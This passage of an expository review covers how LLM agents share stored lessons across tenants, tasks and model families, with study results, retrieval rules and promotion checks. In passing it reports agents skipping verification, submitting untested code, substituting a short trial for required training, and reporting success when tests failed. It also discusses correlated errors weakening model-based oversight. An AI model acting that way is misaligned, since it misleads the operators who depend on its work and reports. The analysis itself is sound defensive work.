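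The researchers explain the difference with a simple model. A memory's embedding has a general part g, which holds for many tasks, and a specific part s, which describes the task it came from. Its level of abstraction is then:

A = |g|² / (|g|² + |s|²)

If the squared length of the general part is 3 and that of the specific part is 1, A is 0.75. In the model, a match between the new task and g makes the memory more useful, and a match with s makes it less useful, because the agent mistakes a superficial resemblance for a real one. The proof that the expected benefit rises with A assumes that the specific part is only noise for an unfamiliar task. It therefore gives little information about a new task of the same kind as the original, for which the specific part may be the most useful.

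Raw records can work well when agents stay in one environment. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, full records of its earlier attempts in the same environment. They tested four environments separately: one code repository, AppWorld's file-system tasks, a simulated laboratory and a database. With the best rule for choosing records, average success rose from 28.8% to 49.4%. The agent no longer had to look up the same software documentation for every AppWorld task or survey the same laboratory rooms each time.

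This gain is far larger than the one from raw records in *Memory Transfer Learning*. The source of the records can't explain all of the difference, because the two studies used different models and Mirtaheri and colleagues gave the agent up to about 76,000 tokens (word fragments) of past experience instead of three retrieved memories. Still, the contrast fits the content of raw records, whose exact commands and file locations save work in the repository they came from but can mislead an agent in another.

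An operator could therefore keep two versions of what an agent learned. The detailed record would stay with the task and environment that produced it, and a short, general insight would be available more widely. Generalizing the lesson also removes many of the names and paths that could identify a customer, but the insight still needs a privacy check before the operator shares it outside the tenant.

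### How lessons from elsewhere do harm

Kim and colleagues examined tasks that the agent had solved without memory but failed with it. They found three main causes:

- Misleading resemblance: the agent retrieves a lesson that looks relevant but comes from a problem with a different structure, and starts from wrong assumptions.
- False confidence from checks: a lesson about testing leads the agent to rely on a superficial check, so it misses part of what the task requires.
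- Good practice in the wrong place: the agent repeats a method that worked before, although it conflicts with the new task.

One agent had to complete a C++ program. It retrieved a workflow that created a single new file for R code, and used the same method to overwrite the existing C++ files without looking at how they were organised. Another agent had to train a model to navigate mazes. An insight advised it to check that all the necessary files existed before starting a long experiment. The agent took this as a reason to do a short trial run instead of the full training, and failed. The advice was sensible and already abstract, so removing details wouldn't have prevented this failure.

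#### Business rules that don't transfer

Results were worse when the lessons were about the rules of a particular business. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) created 24 groups of ten business tasks. The tasks in each group share an environment, such as a company's purchasing records, and in-house rules that a model can't know in advance. An agent learns from five of the tasks and writes a skill, which a new agent loads for the other five.

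Some agents saw the correct answers to the practice tasks and worked out the rules behind them, and some attempted the tasks three times and saw only their scores. Within the same group of tasks, skills learned from answers raised the average score by 5.2 to 16.4 percentage points, depending on the agent, and skills learned from scores raised it by 3.6 to 9.4 points.

Zhou and colleagues then took the skills from three groups (customer quotes, purchasing and investment) and used each group's skills on the other two. Skills learned from answers lowered the score in five of the six combinations. The largest drop, 5.0 points, came when agents used the investment skill for purchasing. Skills learned from scores raised the score in three of the six combinations, by up to 6.5 points, and never lowered it by more than 1.0 point.

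The researchers suggest that agents shown the answers fitted their skills too closely to the practice tasks, while agents that learned from scores developed more general methods. But the customer-quote skill learned from scores raised results on investment tasks by 5.9 points and on its own tasks by only 2.6, which is hard to explain by generality alone. Each combination was tested on five tasks, with three attempts at each. A 5-point loss could come from a 25-point drop on one task, so the difference between the two ways of learning is better supported than any single figure.

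How the agents received the lessons probably also mattered. A coding agent in *Memory Transfer Learning* received the three closest matches from several hundred memories. In *GDPevo*, an agent doing purchasing tasks received the whole investment skill. A search could have left out the investment rules and kept any general advice on checking records. These results are therefore a stronger argument against loading every lesson than against letting agents search other tasks' lessons.

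#### Similar subjects and similar decisions

Two tasks can have different subjects but require similar decisions. In *EvoMemBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up memory in one environment, then froze it and used it in another. Lessons transferred fairly reliably between file management, vehicle control, trading and travel booking. In all four, the agent calls software tools, uses each result to choose the next call and checks the final state. Transfer was less stable between household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a home, and more often had no effect or a negative one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to larger differences in what those tasks require. They didn't vary the decision steps separately, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

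An operator that divides a store by subject could therefore put the boundary in the wrong place. Booking a flight and placing a trade may share more lessons than heating a potato and cleaning a cup, even though the last two both happen in a kitchen. Alder would do better to compare jobs by the evidence the agents look at, the actions they take and the conditions under which they finish than by whether the jobs involve code. Build repair and code review share much of their evidence but differ in their actions and finishing conditions.

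### Harm inside the right partition

Lessons can also mislead agents on the same kind of task that produced them. In the *GDPevo* group on court administration, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 48.4% on the test tasks without a skill and 39.8% with one learned from correct answers. With the same skill, it scored 73.9% on the practice tasks.

The agent had turned details of the practice cases into general rules. Certain fees didn't appear in several answers, so the skill listed them as fees never to charge. Some dates were about 30 days apart, so the skill set a default deadline of 30 days. But the fees and deadlines depended on the jurisdiction, the date and the status of the case. One test case had been postponed and had no final order, so the agent shouldn't have closed it or charged for it yet. On that task, the average score fell from 40.0% without the skill to 17.8% with it.

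A medical group had a similar problem. A practice patient with slightly low potassium and no heart symptoms needed a follow-up at 08:00. A later patient had a lower reading and symptoms of an irregular heartbeat, and needed urgent care and a follow-up at 18:00. An agent that remembered the 08:00 answer but not the condition that made it right would give the later patient the wrong follow-up time.

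Such mistakes complicate the advice to make lessons abstract. A lesson should omit details that don't affect the decision but keep the conditions that do. "Charge no fee" is more abstract but much more dangerous than "charge no fee in this jurisdiction while the case is pending". Zhou and colleagues suggest that each rule state the evidence that triggers it, the outputs it changes and the conditions under which it stops applying. An operator could require the same of every lesson in every partition.

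How a system writes its memory can also matter more than where the memory comes from. In Wang and colleagues' *EvoMemBench* tests, a method called ACE wrote strategies from past tasks in the same environment where the agent then used them. Success rose from 36% to 56% in one tool-use environment but fell from 54% to 14% in another.

Experience that helps an agent can also teach it to skip checks it needs. In the database tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues, agents with records of earlier tasks increasingly submitted their code without first running a query to test it. Their success rate rose slightly, but so did the number of wrong submissions. Dividing the store by task wouldn't prevent this, because the agents learned the shortcut from the same kind of task.

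### One lesson to keep and one to share

Suppose Alder's build-repair agent stores two lessons:

> A. When the build passes, submit the change without further checks.
>
> B. Before changing anything, run the command that failed. Run it again after the change and compare the results.

A lesson is worth following if the time it saves when it is right exceeds the time it costs when it is wrong. If it is right in a share p of tasks, saves g minutes in those and costs h minutes in the others, the average gain per task is:

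pg − (1 − p)h

The table uses invented values for both lessons.

| Lesson and task | p | g | h | Average gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in build repair | 98% | 5 | 60 | 3.7 minutes |
| A in code review | 70% | 5 | 60 | −14.5 minutes |
| B in build repair | 50% | 10 | 2 | 4.0 minutes |
| B in code review | 30% | 10 | 2 | 1.6 minutes |

Lesson A should stay within build repair, where a passing build is nearly always the goal. In review, a passing build is little evidence that the change does what it should, so the lesson would have to be right in more than 92% of reviews to be worth following. Lesson B is useful less often, but a reviewer can safely use it too because an unnecessary check takes only two minutes. It is worth following whenever it is right in more than about 17% of tasks.

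The difference comes mostly from h. A lesson that tells an agent to skip a step can do a lot of damage in the wrong task, while one that adds a quick check usually wastes only a little time. An operator with no measurements yet could reasonably keep lessons that skip steps within their task and share lessons that add checks more freely, although the cases of false confidence show that a check can also mislead an agent.

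Part of Alder's original build lesson is suitable for sharing. The instruction to run the generator script is right only for build repair, but reviewers can also use the fact that the script generates the module. If the lesson states that fact separately, each agent can apply it to its own job.

### Searching the agent's own task first

Scope-first retrieval lets an operator favour lessons from the same task without hiding the others. The system starts with the narrowest relevant scope, which here is the current task, and searches the wider store if it doesn't find enough good lessons. This is a soft partition because all the lessons stay in one store.

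A softer version searches the whole store but adds a bonus to the similarity scores of lessons from the same task. Suppose a reviewer can receive three lessons, and the store has four review lessons, with similarities of 0.52, 0.49, 0.45 and 0.41, and two build lessons, with similarities of 0.55 and 0.50.

| Retrieval rule | Lessons the reviewer receives |
|---|---|
| Flat search, with no preference for any task | Two build lessons and one review lesson |
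| Bonus of 0.04 for review lessons | Two review lessons and one build lesson |
| Bonus of 0.20 for review lessons | Three review lessons |
| Review lessons first, others only to fill empty places | Three review lessons |

Similarity alone was a weak guide in the IBM experiments. A matching task label indicates that the two agents probably had the same goal, which the similarity score does not.

Giving an agent the closest matching lessons can work better than more elaborate ways of choosing them. Kim and colleagues tried having a model pick the best three of 20 candidates, and having it rewrite the retrieved lessons to suit the new task. On three benchmarks, the agent averaged 59.8% with the selected lessons, 60.8% with the rewritten ones and 63.0% with just the closest matches. The researchers suspect that a model can't predict at the start of a long task what the agent will need later.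 An operator could instead let the agent search again when it gets stuck, and widen the scope only then.

Scope-first retrieval suits new tasks well. If Alder starts using the agent to write documentation, there are no documentation lessons yet, so the agent receives the best lessons from build repair and code review. As the agent gains experience with documentation, lessons from that task gradually replace the others, much as in partial pooling.

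The rule becomes too strict, though, once a task has plenty of lessons. Review lessons then fill all three places in every search, so a reviewer never sees a useful lesson from build repair, and the soft partition effectively becomes a hard one. The operator can avoid this by reserving one place for lessons from other tasks. In flat search, conversely, lessons from a busy task can crowd out those from a quiet one, just as other users' preferences crowded out the current user's in the ShareMem tests.

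Alternatively, the operator could put the few habits that help with every task into all agents' standing instructions, and use retrieval only for more specific lessons. The agents would then start with the advice on testing and wouldn't depend on a search for it. But a mistake in those instructions affects every task, so each entry needs more careful checking than an ordinary lesson.

Soft partitions also work better when task labels are unclear. Benchmark tasks are already sorted, but a customer might ask Alder's agent in one request to review a change, repair the build it breaks and update the documentation. Under a hard division, the operator has to pick one store or give the agent access to all three. With scope-first retrieval, a wrong label only moves the most useful lessons further down the list.

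## Dividing the store by model family

Dividing the store by model family would stop Alder's agents on family Q from reading what its agents on family P have learned about the same repository. An operator might accept that loss for two reasons. First, lessons may work best for the model that wrote them. Second, models in the same family may make the same mistakes, miss them in each other's lessons and repeat them, and dividing the store would keep those mistakes from reaching the other family.

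### Reading another model's lessons

In one part of their study of lessons from other coding benchmarks, Kim and colleagues had three models exchange lessons. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Model using the lessons | No lessons | Another model's lessons | Its own lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5 | 51.8 (from DeepSeek V3.2), 52.8 (from Qwen3-Coder) | 54.3 |
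| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6 | 50.1 (from GPT-5-mini) | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2 | 41.3 (from GPT-5-mini) | 41.3 |

Another model's lessons were better than none in every case, though the gain from DeepSeek's lessons was too small to mean much. A model's own lessons were best for two of the three models and tied for Qwen3-Coder. Kim and colleagues suspect that lessons contain biases specific to the model that wrote them, but didn't test this.

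The advantage of a model's own lessons also depends heavily on one benchmark. On ReplicationBench, GPT-5-mini succeeded in 11.9% of attempts with its own lessons and 4.8% with DeepSeek's. These percentages are consistent with 32 and 13 successes in 270 attempts, or three attempts at each of 90 tasks. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5-mini did slightly better with either of the other models' lessons than with its own.

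Lessons about the environment can be shared across model families more safely than lessons about the agent itself. The lesson that Alder's build needs its generator script should clearly work for any model. Other lessons compensate for a weakness of the agent that wrote them. An agent on family P might learn to edit long files in small pieces because it tends to lose its place, but an agent on family Q may only waste time by following this lesson.

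The exchange also did not test an undivided store, the arrangement that matters most to an operator. Each model used either its own lessons or another model's, but in an undivided store an agent could search both. A model that does a little worse with only another model's lessons might still do better with both sets than with its own alone.

### When a stronger model writes the lessons

The ability of the model that writes the lessons can matter more than its family. In *From Experience to Expertise*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write kernels, small programs that each perform a calculation on a specialised chip, for Huawei's Ascend processors. Little public code exists for these processors. The paper cites a test in which GPT-5.2 wrote correct code for 92% of tasks in CUDA, the system for Nvidia's chips, but only 14% in the language for Ascend. Lessons can therefore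 supply knowledge that the models lack.

GLM-5.2 worked through 88 kernels and stored lessons as it went. Two weaker models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next, each built their own store the same way. Each weaker model then attempted the 88 kernels again, once with its own store and once with GLM-5.2's. DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced correct code for 64.8% of the kernels with its own lessons and 72.7% with GLM-5.2's, a gain of seven kernels. Qwen3-Coder-Next improved from 31.8% to 40.9%, a gain of eight.

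But the test favoured GLM-5.2's store. GLM-5.2 had solved 84 of the same 88 kernels while building it, so the store could contain a working approach to kernels that the weaker models had never solved. Its advantage might be smaller on new kernels. Neither weaker model came close to GLM-5.2's score of 95.5%.

In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) separated practice from testing more carefully. GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot and rewrote a file of lessons after each practice attempt. The researchers then froze the file and gave it to other models for 130 test episodes across 26 tasks. Without the file, each model had only an outline of the task, written from one demonstration.

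| Model controlling the robot | Success with the outline only | Success with Astra's lessons added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.8% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.8% | 81.5% |

For Gemini, this is an increase from 31 successful episodes to 70. The comparison doesn't include lessons that Gemini or DeepSeek wrote for themselves, so it can't show whose lessons would have been better. But a model that succeeds in one of 130 episodes has few successes to learn from, so its own store would probably have grown slowly.

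#### Habits that nobody writes down

DeepSeek still failed in a way that Astra's lessons could have prevented. To lift an object, a robot has to squeeze it, which means telling the gripper to close further than the object's width. In 19% of its lifting commands, DeepSeek set the gripper close to the object's measured width, so it didn't squeeze. It did this both with and without the lessons. Astra made the same error in only 5% of its own. Astra consistently closed the gripper fully, so it never recorded that this was necessary.

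The gripper example shows why lessons from a strong model can help a great deal and still leave gaps. Agents tend to write lessons about what went wrong or took effort. If a strong model handles a step correctly from the start, nothing prompts it to write a lesson about that step, and a weaker model that reads the store has to work the step out alone. The weaker model's own failures would be a good source for the missing lesson. If Alder uses a strong model for difficult repairs and a cheaper one for routine repairs, the cheaper model should be able to read the strong model's lessons and add its own. A hard partition between them would prevent the cheaper model from reading those lessons.

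Yao and colleagues suggest that future memories should state such low-level habits explicitly. An operator could look for these habits by comparing what the two models do on the same task, as the researchers did with gripper commands.

#### From one family to another, and from weak to strong

Lessons can also help when the model that wrote them isn't clearly stronger than the model using them. *EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested a shared store on eleven benchmarks with images, including documents, charts and mathematics problems. Gemma4-31B averaged 44.0 points without lessons, 47.2 with a store built from Qwen3.8-27B's attempts and 48.2 with a store built from its own. Gemma scored higher with the Qwen store on five benchmarks and with its own store on another five, and the two stores tied on one.

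A difference of one point is hard to interpret here. The researchers also moved a store between two agent programs that both ran Qwen. This time the agent averaged 54.6 with the other program's store and 53.4 with its own. The choice of agent program can therefore make as much difference as the model's family, and in the opposite direction.

EpiCon may also lose less between families because a separate small model, rather than each agent, writes up the lessons. A store built from Gemma's attempts therefore has the same style as one built from Qwen's. But the small model learned mainly from Qwen's examples, so its style may not be neutral.

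The lessons also helped a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which improved on all four benchmarks that the researchers tried, by 1.7 to 6.0 points.

Zeng and colleagues ran an experiment close to the arrangement missing from the exchange between coding models. One agent program built a store from 1,000 questions, then a second program used it and added lessons from 1,000 more. The first program's average score then rose by 2.1 points with the programs in one order and 3.2 in the other. Both programs ran Qwen, so the experiment didn't test sharing between model families, and the added lessons would probably have helped regardless of which program wrote them. Despite the higher average, one program's score on ParseBench, a test of reading documents, fell from 63.4 to 58.9 after the other program, which was weaker at this task, added its lessons. An operator who opens a store to a second family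 should therefore check the results for each kind of task.

#### Presenting the same lessons differently

Two models that can use the same information may need it in different forms. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested several memory methods on agents that browse websites. The ReasoningBank method raised Qwen3-VL-32B's success rate from 36.3% to 45.4% but lowered GPT-5.4-nano's from 37.9% to 35.5%. Another method, XSkill, raised Qwen's success rate by 4.7 points and lowered GPT's by 13.0.

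The researchers also had a program search for a good way to store and retrieve experience for each model. Every design it found with one model improved the others too, but each model did best with its own design. These designs are code for handling lessons, so the result is weak evidence about the lessons themselves. It does suggest that an operator could keep one store and vary the number, length and ranking of the lessons each family receives. This soft partition keeps all of Alder's lessons available to both families.

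### When models share their mistakes

When tenants' agents all run on one model, the same bad lesson, such as the one about fetching pages of results, can end up in each tenant's store. The model may also let the mistake through at every later stage, because in a typical system it judges whether the run succeeded, condenses the run into a lesson, decides whether to merge the lesson with others and follows it. A model that writes a faulty rule because it seems plausible will probably accept it on review. Partitioning by tenant doesn't add an independent check, because the same model reviews the lessons in every partition.

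Models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, but large and accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

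*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and that models acting as judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. Both studies tested answers to questions rather than stored lessons, and they predate the models in the 2026 experiments. They still give an operator reason to doubt that a second strong model is an independent reviewer.

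#### What a second family adds

Suppose two models review each new lesson and the operator stores it only if both approve. Each model wrongly approves a bad lesson with probability e. If r is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both approve it is:

e² + r × e(1 − e)

If the models' errors are independent, r is 0 and the result is e². If the models always make the same errors, r is 1 and the result is e, so the second review adds nothing. The table uses an e of 20% and invented correlations.

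| Reviewers | r | Bad lessons that both approve |
|---|---|---|
| One model, asked twice | 0.8 | 16.8% |
| Models from two families | 0.3 | 8.8% |
| Fully independent reviewers | 0 | 4.0% |

In this example, checking with a second family stops about half of the bad lessons that would get through if the same model were asked twice. But more than twice as many bad lessons still get through as would with independent reviewers. Some would get past both families for the same reason, such as an error in documentation that both have read.

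Requiring two approvals also blocks some good lessons. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good lessons, the operator loses up to 19% of them. A second review, like a delayed rollout, is therefore easiest to justify for lessons that could cause serious damage.

Having an agent follow a lesson is usually a better check than asking another model about it. If a lesson gives the wrong page size, an agent that follows it will retrieve too few results, whatever the agent's model family. The test will reveal the error only if it includes a case where the page size matters and someone notices the missing results.

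#### Why shared mistakes argue against a hard boundary

A hard boundary between model families P and Q would keep P's typical mistakes out of Q's store. But it would also stop Q's agents from reviewing P's lessons or finding out that they don't work. The operator would get more from Q by letting its agents read P's lessons and recording the results.

The second family also gives the operator a comparison group, which is missing when all agents share the same mistake. If half of the agents run on Q and failures rise only among P's agents, that suggests a fault in P's model or its lessons. To make this comparison, the operator needs to record which model wrote each lesson and which model used it, but the two families don't need separate stores.

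Using two families can lower b, the share of bad lessons that arise in every partition, without reducing the number of bad lessons. If P's typical mistake affects half of the tenants and Q's affects the other half, as many tenants are affected as when all of them ran on P.

A temporary family boundary is reasonable when one family has a known problem. For example, if P's agents often report success when a test has failed, the operator could keep those agents' new lessons out of the common store until Q or a test program has checked the original runs. A permanent boundary would need evidence that a family does worse with both sets of lessons than with its own alone.

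### What a new model should inherit

An operator who never uses two families at once still faces this boundary whenever a new model replaces an old one, because the store contains lessons from a model that no longer runs. The operator can pass on all the lessons, start with an empty store, or test each lesson before passing it on.

#### Passing on the whole store

Letting a new model inherit an existing store takes almost no effort at first and preserves lessons that took years to collect. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *ExpHarness* for keeping what an agent has learned outside the model, because anything trained into the model may have to be trained again when a stronger one appears. Their system has a store of lessons and a small trained program that decides how to search it. When they moved both from a smaller model to a larger one, results came close to those of a system trained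 with the larger model from the start. Moving only one of the two worked less well.

Feng and colleagues also moved both parts from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to Claude Sonnet 4, and the results were again close to those of a system trained for the new model. The gap was clearer when they moved from a larger model to a smaller one. An operator who switches to a smaller model to save money can therefore expect less from the old store. They don't show how the smaller model would have done without lessons in that test, so the old store could still have been better than an empty one.

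Fan and colleagues compared two models from one family, GLM-5.2 and its successor GLM-5.3. Both started with a store built on the 88 kernels and attempted 16 harder ones. GLM-5.2 solved 11 and GLM-5.3 solved 13. On the 11 that both solved, the median speed rose from 3.3 to 7.3 times that of the standard software. The old lessons evidently didn't prevent the new model from doing better. But the researchers didn't test GLM-5.3 with an empty store, so the improvement may come entirely from the model.

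Inheritance also preserves bad lessons and outdated workarounds. For example, a lesson to edit files in small pieces slows down every edit if only the old model needed it. A strong new model may gain little from a store that helped a weaker one.

A bad lesson can become more dangerous after a model upgrade. If agents retrieve a bad skill five times a round and half of the new skills survive, the earlier reproduction number ρ is about 0.65 at GPT-OSS's copying rate, so the copies should die out, but about 1.33 at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate, so they could persist. The formula isn't reliable enough to predict this for a real store, but it suggests that a store that was stable under one model may not be stable under the next.

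#### Starting with an empty store

Starting with an empty store removes the old model's mistakes, but the new model has to relearn everything else. In the earlier example with one partition per tenant, that would mean 40,000 failures at each upgrade.

Emptying the store at every model change most affects learning about rare errors. If the operator changes models every six months, a small tenant that needs almost a year to learn about a rare error will usually lose its progress before then.

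If the new model comes from the same family or has similar training data, it may also write the same faulty lesson about pages of results. The operator would then have discarded the old lessons only to have the same error soon return. Starting empty is easiest to justify when the operator suspects that someone has planted lessons but can't tell which ones.

#### Testing each lesson

A test compares runs with a lesson to runs without it. If the success rate is around 50%, an operator needs about 400 runs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points. For a store with 191 lessons, the size of IBM's after merging, testing every lesson separately would take about 150,000 runs. Detecting a lesson that changes the success rate by 50 points takes only about 16 runs of each kind.

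Testing the whole store at once takes about 800 runs and can show whether inheritance helps on average. A few harmful lessons could go unnoticed among many useful ones, so the operator could then separately test the lessons with instructions to skip checks, delete data or spend money.

The tests can also continue during normal work. Feng and colleagues' system attempts each task with and without lessons while training its search program, and uses the difference as part of the score. An operator could run 5% of tasks both ways after an upgrade, adding about 5% to the cost of running the agents. At 1,000 tasks a week, that gives 50 weekly comparisons and 400 after eight weeks. Actions such as sending a payment shouldn't happen twice, so the second attempt would have to run in a test environment.

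#### Keeping the lessons but doubting their scores

Many stores keep a score for each lesson and use it to rank search results. After an upgrade, these scores describe how well the lessons worked for the old model. Fan and colleagues' system updates a score u with each new result x as follows:

new u = (1 − η)u + ηx

The weight η is 1/(1 + n), where n is how often agents have retrieved the lesson, with a set minimum. A new result has a weight of 10% after nine retrievals and 1% after 99, or the minimum if that is higher. A lesson that helped the old model for years could therefore stay near the top of the search results long after it has stopped helping.

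The operator could keep the text and the score but reset n when the new model arrives. The new model would begin with its predecessor's ranking, which is probably better than none given how well the trained search program transferred. Its own results would soon outweigh the old ones. The researchers didn't test this change. It works only for lessons the new model retrieves, so an old lesson about a rare and dangerous situation would still need a separate test.

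The operator should save a copy of the store before the new model writes anything to it. If the upgrade goes badly, the operator can then restore the old model without the lessons its replacement added.

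## When a lesson may cross from one partition to another

Boundaries between tenants, tasks and model families all keep some useful lessons from agents that need them. Promoting a lesson beyond its own partition lets more of those agents use it, but one careless promotion can spread a bad lesson to every partition at once. An operator can split the decision to promote into steps that each catch a different kind of error.

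| Step | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nominate the lesson | Lessons from failed runs and near-copies of existing ones | Lessons from lucky successes |
| Remove confidential and local detail | Names, addresses and one customer's habits | Details that a model mistakes for general advice |
| Test on the receiver's tasks | Lessons that clearly lower the success rate | Harm in situations that the test tasks don't include |
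| Seek confirmation elsewhere | One agent's accident or one planted text | Mistakes that every agent makes |
| Release to a few partitions and watch | Harm that appears only in real work | Wrong answers that nobody notices |
| Widen the release, or recall the lesson | Copies with a record of their origin | Copies without one, and actions that agents have already taken |

### Nominating a lesson

The simplest rule is to nominate everything that agents store for sharing. ShareMem, the system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, nominates only changes to a user's own lessons. After a task, a model adds, replaces or removes entries in those lessons. The changes then go to the shared pool, where a model decides whether the pool needs them. The paper compares this two-stage method with direct writing, in which the shared pool's model reads every session. It tests both on three groups of 20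 MemoryCode users, with Qwen as the model.

| Group | Shared lessons, two-stage | Score | Shared lessons, direct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 69.3 | 67 | 64.4 |
| Second | 17 | 66.9 | 79 | 66.8 |
| Third | 1 | 71.7 | 82 | 65.7 |

Two-stage writing produced smaller pools and higher scores in all three groups, although its score in the second was only 0.19 points higher. It also used about half as many tokens to build the memories. But the researchers rebuilt each user's own lessons for every run, so changes in those lessons may explain part of the difference in scores. The highest score came with a single shared lesson. Unless that lesson was unusually comprehensive, most of the benefit must have come from the users' own lessons. A third method, which added lessons but never revised them, produced pools of 462 to 493 entries and scored lower than two-stage writing in every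 group.

An operator can also require a run to reach a minimum score before its lessons enter the store. The researchers tried several thresholds for the share of a run's steps that had to be correct. They tested these on Mind2Web, where 20 users' agents started without lessons and learned from their own runs.

| Threshold | Runs that qualified for sharing | Websites in the shared pool | Score with sharing | Score with own lessons only |
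|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 192 | 58 | 37.9% | 37.3% |
| 75% | 80 | 36 | 38.9% | 37.1% |
| 90% | 43 | 23 | 39.0% | 36.2% |
| 99.9% | 34 | 15 | 37.8% | 34.7% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% improved the score with sharing by about one point. At 99.9% this gain disappeared, probably because the few runs that qualified covered few websites. Agents that had only their own users' lessons lost 2.6 points over the full range, since each started with fewer runs. A shared pool can therefore have a stricter entry rule than a private store. However, Mind2Web includes correct answers, whereas a deployed service would have to estimate how well each run went and could mistake a lucky run for a skilful one.

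A good result is evidence that a lesson is useful, but it doesn't give the operator permission to share the lesson. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers.

### Removing confidential and local detail

Alder's own agent can rewrite a lesson before anything leaves Alder's partition. *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that works this way. Each client keeps the records of its runs and sends the server only a patch. The client's model condenses the records into the patch and is told to leave out identifiers and values that belong to one task. The patch contains the full text of any new or changed skills, a list of skills to delete, the run's score and a one-sentence explanation.

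*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uploads users' complete sessions, including every tool call and its result. These records show exactly where a run went wrong, but they also give the server everything confidential in the session. Patches are safer for tenants that must stay apart.

Patches still depend on the client's model to recognise what is confidential. If the model mistakes "cedar-7" for a standard server name, the name goes out with the lesson. An ordinary program could catch this mistake by comparing each patch with a list of Alder's servers, staff and customers, but it would miss a description that identifies Alder without naming it. As with a tear line, the released version should also keep the conditions under which the lesson applies.

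#### Adapting the lesson to the receiver

Removing Alder's details may not be enough to make a lesson useful to Birch. In FederatedSkill, an agent on the server tracks the kinds of work each client can do and the mistakes its model tends to make, then rewrites the other clients' skills to suit each receiver. Yang and colleagues tested this on 20 kinds of business task with three clients, each running a different model in the same agent program. The clients succeeded on 36% to 37% of tasks when each learned alone and on 41% to 43% when they shared skills.

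For five of these task types, the researchers also had the server write a single version of each skill for everyone. Their percentages correspond to the following numbers of successes out of 41 tasks.

| Client's model | Learning alone | Same version for all | Version adapted to each client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| GLM-5 | 20 | 23 | 27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16 | 18 | 23 |

For every model, the common version achieved less than half the gain of the adapted one. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an operator who only removes local detail may lose much of a lesson's value.

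Adapted skills could still do harm. In the full test, results fell in 5 of the 60 combinations of client and task type. The largest drop was Kimi's on distribution-centre audits, from six successes in eight tasks to four. A server that can rewrite every client's skills could also spread a bad skill to all clients. Yang and colleagues assume clients are honest and leave malicious patches to future work.

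### Testing the lesson on the receiver's tasks

Before a lesson moves from Alder's partition to Birch's, Birch's agents should try it on Birch's tasks, since a test on Alder's would only confirm that it works for Alder. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a three-tier system for one agent's skills, and an operator could use that system's tests at a boundary between partitions.

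Agents can read only skills in the Hot tier. A new skill starts in the Cold tier and has to pass three checks to become Warm. A program first confirms that the skill has all the required fields. The agent then works through 14 reserved tasks with and without the skill, and must do at least as well with it. Finally, a model checks the skill for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. A Warm skill becomes Hot only if it improves results when combined with the existing Hot skills.

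Shang and colleagues let an agent learn from 50 command-line tasks over five rounds. It started with three handwritten skills and a success rate of 46%.

| Round | Skills without checks | Success | Skills with checks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

The success rate kept rising with the checks, but without them it rose for three rounds and then fell almost to its level after the first. However, the researchers measured these rates on the same tasks that produced the skills, and each has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. On 25 new tasks, the checked skills raised the success rate from 32% to 44%, a difference of three tasks, but this comparison doesn't include the unchecked skills. On 200 simpler tasks, the 179 unchecked skills raised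 the rate from 57.5% to 65.5%, and the checked skills raised it to 69.0%. The decline without checks may therefore be real for long tasks, but confirming it would take a larger test.

Trying the skills on reserved tasks mattered more than having the model review them. Without the trial, the final success rate was 62% instead of 72%. Removing the model's review lowered it to 68%, and removing the format check lowered it to 70%, a difference of one task.

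Fourteen tasks are too few to reliably reveal rare harm. If a lesson misleads agents in a situation that arises in 5% of tasks, there is a 49% chance (0.95¹⁴) that none of the 14 includes it. Birch could improve the test by choosing some tasks where the lesson should apply and others where it only seems to apply, such as a build whose module someone deleted by accident.

#### When a test result is luck

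SkillClaw shows how chance can look like improvement. Eight simulated users worked during the day, and each night a model proposed changes to their shared skills and tested them. Accepted changes went to all eight users the next morning. Five times over the six days, there was no new skill to test, so the system retested the existing set. It rejected the set three times and accepted it twice, although nothing had changed.

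Some of the reported gains came directly from these retests. The score on safety tasks stayed at 24% for four days, then rose to 32% after a retest of the same skills. On search tasks, 4.55 of the 11.82 points gained also came from retests.

Contrary to what Ma and colleagues argue, the released skills can get worse even though the system accepts only measured improvements, because the tests have random error. If the true success rate stays at 30% and each nightly measurement is typically off by 4 points, the best of six measurements will average about 35%. An operator should therefore test a promising lesson again on fresh tasks and judge it by the second result.

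#### Lessons that do harm only together

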